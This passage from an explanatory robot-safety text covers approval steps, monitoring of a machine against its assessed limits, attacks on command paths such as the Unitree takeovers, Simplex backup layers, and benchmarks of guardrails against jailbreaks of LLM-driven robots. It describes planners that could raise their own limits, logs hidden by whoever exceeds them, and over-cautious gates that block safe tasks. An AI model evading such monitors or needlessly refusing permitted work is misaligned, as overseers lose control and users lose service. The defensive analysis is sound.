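h = n × u × (1 − c).

A wider domain changes n and u. If the invented robot also worked in the loading bay, it might meet people ten times as often. Even if its model handled each encounter as well as it does in the aisles, h would rise tenfold. The model might also do worse, because the bay has forklifts, wet floors and direct sunlight that the tests did not include. Correa-Jullian and colleagues warn that behaviour specified as safe under nominal conditions may be unsafe in unforeseen ones. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025)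 includes the reuse of robots beyond their original safety limits among the difficulties identified at a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies.

More authority leaves people less time to react. An operator watching the robot might need 2 s to notice a mistake and send a stop command. At 1.5 m/s, the robot covers 3.0 m in that time and another 0.75 m while braking. At 2.0 m/s, the total rises from 3.75 m to 5.33 m, so c falls even though the operator is as attentive as before. Similarly, if a driver whose hands are off the wheel needs one extra second to take hold of it, a car at 100 km/h travels another 28 m. If the machine gains control of other equipment, the hazard analysis may not include the new hazards, in which case nobody will have estimated u for them.

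Less supervision changes the operator's job. When the approval step is on, the robot waits for the operator to look at a request, but when it is off, the operator has to notice a mistake while the robot is already moving, perhaps while watching twenty other robots. A test of how well operators judge requests at a console is weak evidence of how well they can do this. The bodies at the British workshop expected a safety case to include evidence that operators can intervene when needed, and measures against foreseeable misuse. These were expert opinions rather than test results, but the need for evidence about intervention follows from the formula, because a safety case that takes credit for c needs evidence for c in the job that operators actually do.

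### What an approval step is worth

Suppose the invented robot asks to enter the packing area 20 times an hour, and 1 request in 10,000 is unsafe, for example because somebody is kneeling behind a bench. Without an operator checking requests, the robot would make an unsafe entry every 500 hours on average. An operator who catches 9 of 10 unsafe requests reduces that to one every 5,000 hours. Switching off the approval step returns the rate to one every 500 hours, even though the robot itself is no worse.

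| Share of unsafe requests caught | Average time between unsafe entries |
|---|---|
| 99% | 50,000 hours |
| 90% | 5,000 hours |
| 50% | 1,000 hours |
| None | 500 hours |

If the manager switches off the step for even a tenth of requests, the robot carries out 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of its unsafe plans instead of 10%, which nearly doubles the hazard rate.

The share of 9 in 10 is itself an assumption. This operator would see about one unsafe request in twelve weeks of full-time work, among some 10,000 harmless ones, and would be unlikely to examine each one carefully. A team can measure the catch rate by mixing in test requests that the operator should refuse but that do no harm if approved. If the operator refuses 90 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%, so the step could reduce the hazard rate by a factor of anywhere from about 6 to 18. The operator also needs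 information that the model lacks. If both rely on the same camera images, anything that hides a worker from the cameras hides the worker from both.

There is a reasonable case for removing approval steps. Operators make mistakes, waiting robots block aisles, and a better model could make up for the lost factor of ten. In this example, the share of unsafe requests would have to fall to 1 in 100,000. About 300,000 requests without an unsafe one would be good evidence of that, and 50 robots would produce them in 300 hours. The company could collect this evidence with the approval step still on. Somebody would also have to review the requests that the operator approved, because the operator misses some unsafe ones. At ten seconds each, this would take more than 800 hours, which is a lot of work but feasible for a company that wants to run the fleet for years. The manager with the backlog skipped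 this work, and so had no evidence that the robot was safe enough without an operator.

### Government guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries addressed human oversight in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

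The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. For a system that only makes recommendations, engineers can use the plant's existing process for approving changes. The agencies urge more caution with systems that influence control directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where AI updates the control logic itself, they recommend requiring a person to intervene at certain points, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

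The planning agent with write access would go against much of this. According to the agencies, language models typically work on business networks, possibly with data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system lasting access back in. In a plant built that way, an administrator could give the agent write access only if somebody also built a connection, which a colleague would be more likely to notice than a changed permission.

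CISA and the other agencies also want plant owners to be able to switch off AI features and return to conventional automation or manual operation. That only works if staff can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode their skills and their awareness of what is happening. The same could happen to the operator who approves thousands of harmless requests, so keeping a human in the loop does not by itself justify a factor of ten.

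The advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene or what share of bad decisions they must catch. A safety case needs these figures, so a plant owner who follows the advice still has to supply them.

### Comparing a machine with its assessed limits

An assurance team can write the assessed limits in a file that a program can read, and have the program compare them with what the machine is doing. For the invented robot, the comparison might look like this:

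| Quantity | Assessed limit | Source of the actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Automatic, with the approval step on | Safety controller |
| Location | Marked aisles, and the packing area after approval | Fixed markers and door sensors |
| Speed | 1.5 m/s | Wheel sensors |
| Permissions | No control of doors or conveyors | Access lists on the doors and conveyors |
| Approvals | One for each entry to the packing area | Operator's console |

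The software that plans the robot's actions must not be able to write to this file or to the sources of the actual values. Otherwise a faulty or compromised planner could raise the limit along with the speed, and the comparison would not reveal the problem. A manager in a hurry must not be able to change them either, so the assessment team should sign the file and keep it on a separate computer. The Korean suspects allegedly shared advice on how to stop their cars from recording that the feature had been on. A log is of little use if the person exceeding the limit can control it. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. An investigator could then see whether the agent or an engineer had changed a setting.

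For approvals, the program can compare two independent counts. If the door sensor registers 140 entries in a shift and the console records 128 approvals, the robot entered 12 times without approval. A script that approved every request would make the counts match, but it would probably answer much faster than a person could look at the request, and it would also approve test requests that an operator should refuse.

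Some limits depend on each other. Suppose the assessors allowed 1.5 m/s in the aisles but only 0.5 m/s in the packing area. A program that checked location and speed separately would accept a robot crossing the packing area at 1.5 m/s, so the file has to list the permitted combinations.

The program also has to make the comparison often enough to meet the safety target used earlier, which allows the robot to spend about five minutes a year with its speed set to 2.0 m/s. If the program compared the speed every ten seconds and stopped the robot as soon as it found a change, the target would allow about 30 such changes a year. If it compared the speed only once a day, a single change could last the full five minutes or longer.

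Tesla's response to the unlocking devices shows that remote checks can work on real machines. From April 2026, the company detected such devices remotely and disabled the feature in affected cars, according to Tom's Hardware. Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* quotes a message telling owners that their car had detected an unauthorised device and some driver-assistance functions were off as a precaution. The detection rate is unknown, because neither report includes an estimate of how many devices Tesla missed, and Teslarati gives no source for its figure of more than 100,000 modified cars in China.

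Tesla withdrew the extra autonomy without stopping the cars, which is useful wherever stopping may be unsafe. The program could similarly restore the lower speed or turn the approval step back on in the hypothetical robot. This is safe only if the rest of the robot can be trusted, which is uncertain because someone who changed one setting may have changed others.

This kind of comparison detects an escalation only after it has begun, unlike a gate that checks each action before the robot carries it out. It also depends on accurate readings, so an attacker who falsifies the robot's position can hide that it has left its aisles. And it covers only the limits that somebody wrote down. If the safety case relied on an unstated assumption that no visitors walk through the warehouse at night, the program won't raise an alarm when the company starts running the robot during evening tours.

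## Compromised command paths

The fourth assumption in the invented robot's safety case is that its commands are genuine and arrive in time. If an unauthorised person can tell the robot where to go, or hold back a stop command, the assumption is false even if the sensors work and the software is the assessed version.

### From the operator to the motors

Suppose an operator sees the invented robot heading for a spill and presses "stop" on the console. The console sends the order to the fleet server, which passes it over Wi-Fi to the robot's main computer. Middleware, the software that carries messages between programs inside a machine, then delivers the order to the motor controller, which brakes the wheels. An order to fetch a tote takes the same route, except that the model first turns it into a stream of speed and position targets.

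The safety case takes four properties for granted on every link of this path:

- Right sender: the message comes from the person or program it claims to come from, and that sender may give the order.
- Unaltered content: the message says what the sender wrote.
- Freshness: the message is new, not a copy of an earlier one.
- Timely arrival: the message arrives while it can still make a difference.

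| Attack | Property it breaks | Example with the invented robot |
|---|---|---|
| Forging | Right sender | A stranger's laptop approves an entry to the packing area |
| Altering | Unaltered content | A speed limit of 0.5 m/s becomes 1.5 m/s on the way |
| Replaying | Freshness | The robot receives yesterday's approval again |
| Delaying | Timely arrival | A stop order arrives 2 s late |
| Blocking | Timely arrival | A stop order never arrives |

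A replayed approval would pass any check of its sender and content, because a real operator wrote it. A delayed stop order would pass the same checks, but a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel another 3 m during a 2 s delay, four times its braking distance.

Protecting one link in a command path does not protect the others. If the Wi-Fi link is secure but the middleware accepts messages from any program, one compromised program inside the robot can drive the motors. An intruder on the fleet server can send orders with the server's valid credentials, and the robot cannot detect that they did not come from an operator. For approvals, the designers could have the console sign each message and the robot check the signature, so that the server only relays the message.

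### Safety messages on an untrusted network

Industrial engineers have long had to send safety messages over networks that lose and corrupt data. They usually use the "black channel" approach, in which the devices at both ends check every message and the safety argument does not rely on the network between them. Walter (2025), in a lecture for Siemens, gives factory networks and Wi-Fi as examples of black channels. The current edition of the standard IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2024) sets out common principles for this approach.

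PROFIsafe is one protocol of this kind. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe the solution*, a message may get lost, arrive twice, late or in the wrong order, contain corrupted data, or come from the wrong place. The protocol uses four measures against these errors:

- Consecutive numbers reveal lost, repeated and out-of-order messages.
- A time limit with acknowledgement reveals messages that are late or missing.
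- A codename shared by sender and receiver reveals misdirected messages.
- A cyclic redundancy check, the checksum described earlier, reveals corrupted data.

With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly corrupted message passes with a probability of about 2⁻³², or once in 4.3 billion corrupted messages. Walter gives a limit for SIL 3 of less than 10⁻⁹ dangerous communication failures per hour. If the checksum were the only protection, the receiver could therefore tolerate about

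10⁻⁹ × 4.3 × 10⁹ = 4.3

corrupted messages per hour. At 100 messages per second, that is one in 84,000.

This calculation does not apply to an attacker, who can recompute the checksum. None of the four measures depends on a secret key, so an attacker who knows the codename and the current number can also continue the sequence.

With a message authentication code, the sender computes

tag = MAC(K, sender, receiver, number, content),

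where K is a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. Without K, an attacker has to guess the tag. A 32-bit tag might seem no better than a 32-bit checksum, since a random guess succeeds once in 4.3 billion attempts. But the attacker really does have to guess, and at 1,000 attempts per second this would take about 50 days on average. A longer tag, or a limit on failed attempts, makes guessing hopeless. Including the number in the calculation also prevents replays, as long as the receiver rejects numbers it has already accepted.

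No code can guarantee that a message arrives. For the invented robot, the fleet server could send a "may run" message every 0.1 s, and the robot could brake after 0.5 s without one. If somebody blocked the link, the robot would travel 0.75 m before braking and another 0.75 m while braking. If the server instead sent a single "stop" message when needed, an attacker could keep the robot driving by blocking that message. With the "may run" design, however, anyone who can jam the Wi-Fi can stop the robot, which is a problem wherever stopping is unsafe.

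IEC's abstract for IEC 61784-3 refers to functional safety requirements but does not mention deliberate attacks. The Slovenian standards institute's catalogue entry for the standard (SIST, 2021) lists a separate series, IEC 62443, for industrial network security. A certificate for a safety protocol is therefore good evidence about accidental errors, but an assurance team needs other evidence to claim that nobody can forge a command.

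### Takeovers of Unitree robots

In 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre showed that someone within Bluetooth range of walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree could gain root access, meaning unrestricted control of a robot's computer. The attack used the wireless set-up procedure that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) traces the problem to unchecked input and to encryption keys that were identical in every robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists as affected firmware up to 1.4.4 for the G1 and H1 humanoids and up to 1.1.8 for the four-legged Go2 and B2.

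Every robot shares the same key, so using it proves only that the sender knows it, and Makris had published it in July 2025. The weakness also affected more than set-up. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a separate audit of the Go2, found that all later communication, including the channel for motion commands, depends on trust established during Bluetooth set-up.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and published the flaw in September, after the company had stopped replying, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

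Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found that the G1's internal links were exposed because its programs exchange messages without encryption. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, adds that part of the middleware had been out of support since May 2023. He nevertheless calls the G1's security architecture probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot, partly because it generates new passwords at every start. This praise needs some caution, because his comparison with the industry credits the G1 with having no hard-coded secrets, which the shared keys contradict, and because his company develops the AI security tool promoted in both papers. The Bluetooth flaw has its own vulnerability record, so the evidence for it does not depend on his judgement alone.

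#### A genuine button press

Laflamme and a fellow researcher found two more ways to gain root access to a Go2, described in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, February 2026). On firmware 1.1.7, the robot accepted middleware messages from an unauthenticated sender. On version 1.1.11, the researchers altered preprogrammed actions stored in the owner's phone app.

In both demonstrations, pressing a button on the robot's own controller started the attacker's program. Authenticating the button press would not help, because the press could be fresh, unaltered and from the rightful operator, and the attacker had instead changed how the robot responded to it. A safety case that relies on a button therefore also has to cover the stored program that the button starts, with the same identity checks as for firmware.

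#### The August 2026 takeover of the G1

Laflamme then published two flaws in the G1 EDU, a separate model from the basic G1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes how someone on the same network could reach the robot's internal command messages without logging in. Attacks using the other flaw began over Bluetooth, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies it as "Missing Authentication for Critical Function". Either flaw gave an attacker root access to the computer that controls the motors, camera and speaker. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots and reported that they affected firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026).

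The Bluetooth route required a key specific to each robot, which should have been safer than one key shared by every robot. But Unitree's cloud service would supply that key to any valid account without checking who owned the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added an ownership check in July 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme says that firmware version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not tested it. An owner should install the update, but an assessor would need test results before accepting that it works.

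Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme as saying that an attacker could disable collision detection and other safety checks on the G1, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). This is a plausible consequence of root access, but Laflamme was not describing a case in which a G1 hit someone. He also showed that one compromised G1 could take over another, though he tested this on only two robots in one room, and the July fix blocked that version of the attack.

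An attacker with the same access to the invented robot's main computer could drive its wheels and arm. The scanner's separate controller would still stop the robot if the main computer cannot change that controller's settings. At shelf height, where the safety case relies on the model to detect people, the attacker could switch off that detection. Only the limits on the arm's speed and force would then protect a worker, and only if the main computer cannot change them either.

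Unitree's robots are not necessarily less secure than its competitors'. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on them because they are available and affordable. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes another commercial platform with no disclosed vulnerabilities, but it has no published independent audit either, so the lack of disclosures is weak evidence that it is secure. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports on a new public database in which 167 of 255 robot vulnerabilities (65.5%) can be exploited without a login or any action by the user. This is a share of known vulnerabilities rather than of robots, but it suggests that missing authentication is common.

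### A car and a patrol robot

Many cars connect their brake, steering and engine computers through a shared network called a CAN bus. A classic CAN message carries an identifier that labels its content and a 15-bit checksum, but no proof of who sent it. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek reached a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile data connection and altered the firmware of a chip in its entertainment system. They could then send messages on the car's internal network that interfered with the transmission, brakes and steering. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

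The attack combined an unauthorised change with forged commands. The altered chip sent forged commands to computers that nobody had altered, so checking the brake computer's firmware would have revealed nothing.

Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises an INCIBE advisory on three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. A modified app could join a live session without the operator noticing. An attacker on the local network could cut off the operator and stop them from regaining control.

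The advisory describes vulnerabilities rather than an accident, and it reported no fix. The last flaw undermines any safety claim that the operator can take over when something goes wrong. If the robot only lost contact with its operator, it could enter a safe state. With this flaw, it might keep receiving commands from somebody else and therefore not enter that state.

### When a stranger gives a spoken order

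Suppose the invented robot also has a microphone so that packers can call it to a bench. A visitor says "come to bench four", and the robot obeys. This is a compromised command path, because the assumption that the order came from somebody entitled to give it is false. Although the microphone is a sensor as well as a command channel, this is not manipulated perception, because it picked up the visitor's words correctly and the assumption about sensors still holds.

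If the visitor instead played a recording of a forklift's horn to make the robot register a forklift nearby, that would be manipulated perception, because the robot would have received false information about its surroundings but no command. A recording of a packer's voice saying "come to bench four" would be a replayed command, even if it also fooled a voice-recognition check.

This is also why a notice taped to a tote belongs under perception. The designers never intended the robot to take orders through its cameras. If they had given the packers printed cards for directing the robot, a stranger's card would be a forged command.

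A better microphone would only help the robot understand the visitor more clearly. The designers could instead require the packer to confirm each spoken order on a handset with a personal login, or restrict the voice channel to "stop". Accepting "stop" from anyone nearby makes sense because a visitor may be the first to see a danger, but the designers would have to consider where a false "stop" could cause harm.

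### Comparing commands with movements

Authenticated, numbered messages and time limits let a receiver reject bad messages, but they do not help if the attacker controls the receiver or a device with a valid key. An assurance team can look for such attacks by comparing records of the commands the console sent, the commands the robot accepted, and the movements the robot made.

| Discrepancy | Possible attack | Ordinary cause |
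|---|---|---|
| Sent but not accepted | Blocking | Poor Wi-Fi reception |
| Accepted but not sent | Forging or replaying | Missing entries in the console's log |
| Accepted with different content | Altering | Incompatible software versions |
| Accepted late | Delaying | A busy network |
| Movement without a matching command | Takeover of the robot's computer or motor controller | A fault, or somebody pushing the robot |

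Some discrepancies are much stronger evidence of an attack than others. If the server sends ten messages a second and the Wi-Fi loses one in 1,000, 36 messages go missing every hour without an attack. But the robot should never accept a command that has no record of being sent, so a single case justifies stopping the robot, if that is safe, and investigating. In the Vision 60 example, commands from the hidden second app would be this kind of discrepancy, if the robot recorded them.

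Movements are harder to compare because an order to fetch a tote allows many routes. At the level of the motors, the team can compute

r = |v_measured − v_commanded|

after allowing for the time the robot needs to change speed. If r normally stays below 0.1 m/s, a robot that drives at 2.0 m/s with a target of 1.5 m/s stands out immediately. But if an attacker forges the target itself, the motors follow it correctly and r stays near zero. To catch that, the team has to compare the robot's route and speed with the task that the operator assigned.

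An attacker with root access can falsify both the list of accepted commands and the robot's own record of its movements. Any comparison of the two should therefore run on another computer and use at least one independent measurement, such as door sensors, fixed markers or the safety controller's reading of wheel speed. Even then, the comparison can detect an unauthorised movement only after it has begun.

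### Delay, lost keys and stolen accounts

Engineers may object that authentication takes time. In an earlier example, an added check of 0.1 s made the invented robot's 3.2 m protective zone too shallow. The original calculation required 3.07 m, which leaves 0.13 m to spare. Each extra second of reaction time adds 3.1 m to the required depth, because the robot and the person are approaching each other at 1.5 and 1.6 m/s. The designers can therefore afford a delay of

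0.13 / 3.1 ≈ 0.042 s,

or 42 milliseconds. A modern processor usually needs well under a millisecond to authenticate a short message, which would add less than 4 mm. An old motor controller may be much slower, so the team should measure the delay on the actual hardware when it is busiest. If the check takes too long, they can enlarge the zone or reduce the robot's speed.

Lost keys are a more serious problem. A robot whose key has expired or been deleted may reject every command, including an order to stop. If a fleet of 50 robots renews its keys every month and 1 renewal in 1,000 fails, a renewal will fail about once every 20 months. Keeping the old key valid until the robot confirms the new one would let many robots still accept commands after a failed renewal. The scanner and the stop button on the robot should work without a key. A shared spare key for emergencies would bring back the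 weakness that Unitree's robots had in 2025.

Authentication also cannot distinguish an operator from a thief using the operator's account. The Hacker News notes that even after Unitree's cloud fix, someone with an account linked to the robot or a previously obtained key could still carry out the Bluetooth attack. A valid credential can grant too many rights. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could use the certificate from one Shark robot vacuum to command others until the manufacturer fixed this on its servers in July 2026.

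In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They worked through the companies' own control systems, and the companies believed the attackers had obtained legitimate login details beforehand. Message authentication between the control room and the breakers would not have stopped them, because the commands came from computers authorised to send them.

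A stolen account is less dangerous if the machine limits what any account can do. In the warehouse example, the motor controller could refuse speeds above 1.5 m/s regardless of who requests them, and approval to enter the packing area could require someone to press a button at its entrance as well as log in. The company would also have to replace the robot's keys after a theft, because changing the operator's password doesn't disable a key the thief has already copied.

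## Backup safety layers and emergency stops under attack

The invented robot's safety scanner does not depend on the learned model, the fleet server or the Wi-Fi. An engineer could therefore accept that all four security conditions can occur and still argue that nobody will get hurt if a small, separately certified safety layer stops the robot whenever a person comes near, regardless of what the model does or who is giving orders.

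A backup safety layer can still protect against some hazards during an attack, but only if the attacker cannot reach the layer, the layer can recognise the hazard, and its response is itself safe.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two runs the machine.

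In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. A fast but unproven program can do the work if a simple check confirms that its output is correctly sorted, and a slow, proven program takes over if it is not. Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. The monitor therefore checks only whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying out the command, and allows it if so. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the conditions that a simpler second controller, derived from the 747's, can handle.

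The monitor has to act early because machines have inertia. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of adding a margin for how far the machine can move between two checks. The invented robot needs 1.05 m to stop. If a monitor checked the robot's distance to a shelf every 0.1 s, the robot could travel another 0.15 m between checks, so the brakes would have to take over at 1.20 m. Some monitors also predict what others will do. The one in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction for a short time, so its prediction would be wrong if the driver swerved on purpose.

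A safety layer can also limit speed. Suppose the scanner's controller has its own wheel sensor and brakes the example robot if it reaches 1.55 m/s. Just below that speed, the robot needs a zone of 3.18 m, so the existing 3.2 m is still enough. Raising the top speed in the main software would no longer endanger a person in front of the scanner. The safety case would then have to show that nobody can change the controller's limit.

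### What the layer must not share

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and the simple part works correctly despite every fault the design allows for. The first is the hardest to secure against an attacker, because anything the two parts share may give access to both.

| Shared item | How one event could defeat both parts |
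|---|---|
| Sensors | False images mislead the model and the safety layer |
| Software | A crash of the operating system stops both |
| Power | A voltage drop resets the scanner's controller while the motors keep running |
| Maintenance access | An intruder with one password alters both |
| Update route | One malicious update replaces both |

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if an operating-system fault crashes the safety controller or the monitor, the safety guarantee no longer holds. In the Triton attack, the attackers reached a dedicated safety controller through its engineering workstation, so separate hardware is not enough if maintenance access is shared.

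A safety layer can also share parts with the system it protects in less obvious ways. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a collision filter that uses the robot model's internal attention to tell the target from the obstacles. This avoids the need for a second vision model, but altering the robot model could then also compromise the filter.

Even a small overlap between the main computer and the safety layer can cancel most of the layer's benefit. If 1 in 10 attackers who take over the main computer can also disable the safety layer, the layer reduces the risk from such attackers by a factor of at most 10, however reliable its hardware is.

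#### A test with malicious code

*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes a Simplex system built to withstand malware in the main controller. The researchers put the safety controller and the monitor on a separate chip and tested the system on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls unless a motor keeps it balanced. The chip checked both the pendulum's motion and how long each run of the control program took. When the researchers inserted extra instructions, the chip could detect the change in running time within 5.7 microseconds. A monitor that tracked only the pendulum took 100 milliseconds to detect a command meant to topple it.

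This is good evidence that a separate chip can respond to a compromised controller. But the researchers did not attack the chip, and they assumed that only authorised engineers could access it and that nobody updated the system remotely. The invented robot's manufacturer sends updates over the network, so its engineers would have to show that those updates cannot reach the scanner's controller. A large learned model's running time may also vary more than a pendulum controller's, which would make the timing check less sensitive.

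We found few published tests of Simplex under deliberate attack. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies Simplex to drones facing denial-of-service attacks. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) evaluates Simplex on a car following another car, but assumes no adversary in that evaluation.

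### Hazards the layer cannot recognise

Suppose the invented robot also carries totes of hot metal parts from an oven to a rack behind a barrier, where they have to cool. An altered model makes the robot leave one on a packing bench instead. The scanner still stops the robot whenever someone crosses its path, and the robot touches nobody, but ten minutes after it drives away, a packer reaches into the tote and burns her hand.

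The scanner worked correctly, but it measures distances just above the floor, and the burn did not depend on any of those distances. A tote of unsheathed blades in the wrong place would cause the same problem. Stopping the robot after it has released the tote would not help either, because the hazard no longer involves the robot.

Mohan and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of Stuxnet, malware that damaged motors by running them alternately at very high and very low frequencies. A monitor not designed to check for this would have let the commands through.

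The company could add a separate temperature sensor to the gripper and a rule that the gripper may not release a hot tote at a packing bench. The safety layer would then need trustworthy position data as well, and each further hazard might need another sensor and rule. The layer was trusted because it was small, and with enough additions it no longer would be. It may be simpler to put hot parts in totes that do not fit on the packing benches.

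### Gates that check each action

A gate examines what the model proposes before the machine carries it out, so it can cover hazards that a scanner cannot. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the founder of the company STATE16, distinguishes five decisions a gate can make: allow the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or refer it to a person. In the review's example, a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 m to stop, including a margin, but something blocks its view and only 0.8 m is reliably clear. The gate should not allow the movement, even though the instruction to fetch a pallet is harmless and the model is confident.

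Safety filters are gates that change a proposed movement only as much as needed to keep the machine within safe limits. According to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), such a filter can use the distance to the *perceived* obstacle, so it depends on perception too. Its corrections can also push the model into situations unlike those in its training.

*Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) showed in simulation that false sensor data can make a safety filter accept unsafe actions. The filter remains effective while its estimate of the machine's state is correct, so a separate check of the data can help. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a robot's camera images with its joint movements. In tests that replayed frozen images to the robot, this check triggered a safe failure in every trial. It would need trustworthy joint sensors to work during an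 attack.

#### How well gates resist malicious instructions

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tested RoboGuard, a gate for robots that plan with a language model. A second language model, which never sees the user's instructions, turns general rules such as "do not harm people" into specific rules for the robot's current map. A conventional program then checks the plan against these rules. In simulation, the attack that was most effective against the unguarded planner succeeded in 92.3% of attempts, and adding the gate reduced this to 2.3%. An attacker who could see the gate's internal state succeeded in 5.2% of attempts. On a real wheeled robot, none of 35 attacks got past the gate.

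The conventional program provably enforces the rules it receives, so failures came from missing or wrong rules, for example when the second model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. The researchers also say that the gate needs an accurate map and that a severely compromised map would cause safety failures.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six gates in a household simulator. They used five kinds of attack on 300 unsafe instructions, and ran 300 safe instructions to see how often the gates got in the way. Without a gate, the attacks led to harm in 47.74% of episodes. These are the results for three of the gates:

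| Gate | Harm under attack | Intervened on unsafe instructions | Intervened on safe instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 19.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading only the instruction | 20.1% | 60.0% | 2.7% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it intervened on safe instructions almost as often as on unsafe ones. The robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a gate. Switching the robot off most of the time could provide nearly the same protection. *RoboSafe* (2025), the paper that introduced the gate, reports a similarly low figure of 5.22% for one kind of attack. It also reports a negligible delay, whereas safe tasks in the benchmark took 4.45 times as long.

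RoboGuard also did much worse than in its own trials, with harm in 23.85% of episodes. The benchmark used different tasks and a different robot planner, so it does not refute the earlier result, but a team should not assume that a developer's figure applies to its own machine. The attackers in the benchmark could change only the instructions, not the sensors or the gate. None of these results comes close to the failure rates that a safety integrity level requires. Gates can therefore supplement a safety function, but present evidence does not justify using them to replace one.

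Wang and colleagues found that gates that check each movement often intervened after the robot had carried out part of the task. If the robot has already picked up a hot tote, blocking its next movement leaves it holding the tote.

### When stopping is dangerous

The fifth assumption in the invented robot's safety case is that stopping is safe. With other machines or in other situations, stopping may cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

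Suppose a false obstacle, perhaps a reflection in a mirror, makes a self-driving car brake halfway across a junction. Another car approaches at 50 km/h, and a building hides the stopped car until it is 20 m away. If the second driver takes 1 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s², the cars collide at about 37 km/h. It would be safer for the self-driving car to clear the junction before stopping, but it needs a trustworthy view of the road ahead to do that.

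A drone that switches off its motors at a height of 20 m hits the ground at about 71 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Hovering uses up the battery, and landing safely requires information about what is below. Aircraft designers have long had to plan for emergencies in which simply stopping can be unsafe. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the safety controller in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

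If the hypothetical robot stops with a 15 kg tote above a worker, its arm must hold the weight without power and its gripper must stay closed. But if the arm has pinned the worker against a shelf, locked joints keep her there. So the designers must give a colleague a way to release the arm by hand without dropping the tote.

In a chemical reactor that produces heat, stopping every pump also stops the cooling. If the temperature then rises by 2 °C a minute and the safe limit is 30 °C away, the operators have 15 minutes before the reactor reaches that limit. A safe shutdown would cut off the ingredients but keep the cooling and the stirrer running. It needs trustworthy readings of temperature and coolant flow, and a power supply that the shutdown does not cut.

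Stopping is therefore not always safe. A safety case should specify where, with what load and for how long the machine can safely stop, and which parts must keep working.

### Provoked stops

An attacker may be able to cause harm by triggering a safety function instead of defeating it. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) looks for ways that ordinary-looking objects near the road could make self-driving software so cautious that the car never reaches its destination. Excess caution can be dangerous even without an attacker. The paper shows a Waymo car that got stuck in the middle of a road, so other drivers had to pass it in the opposite lane.

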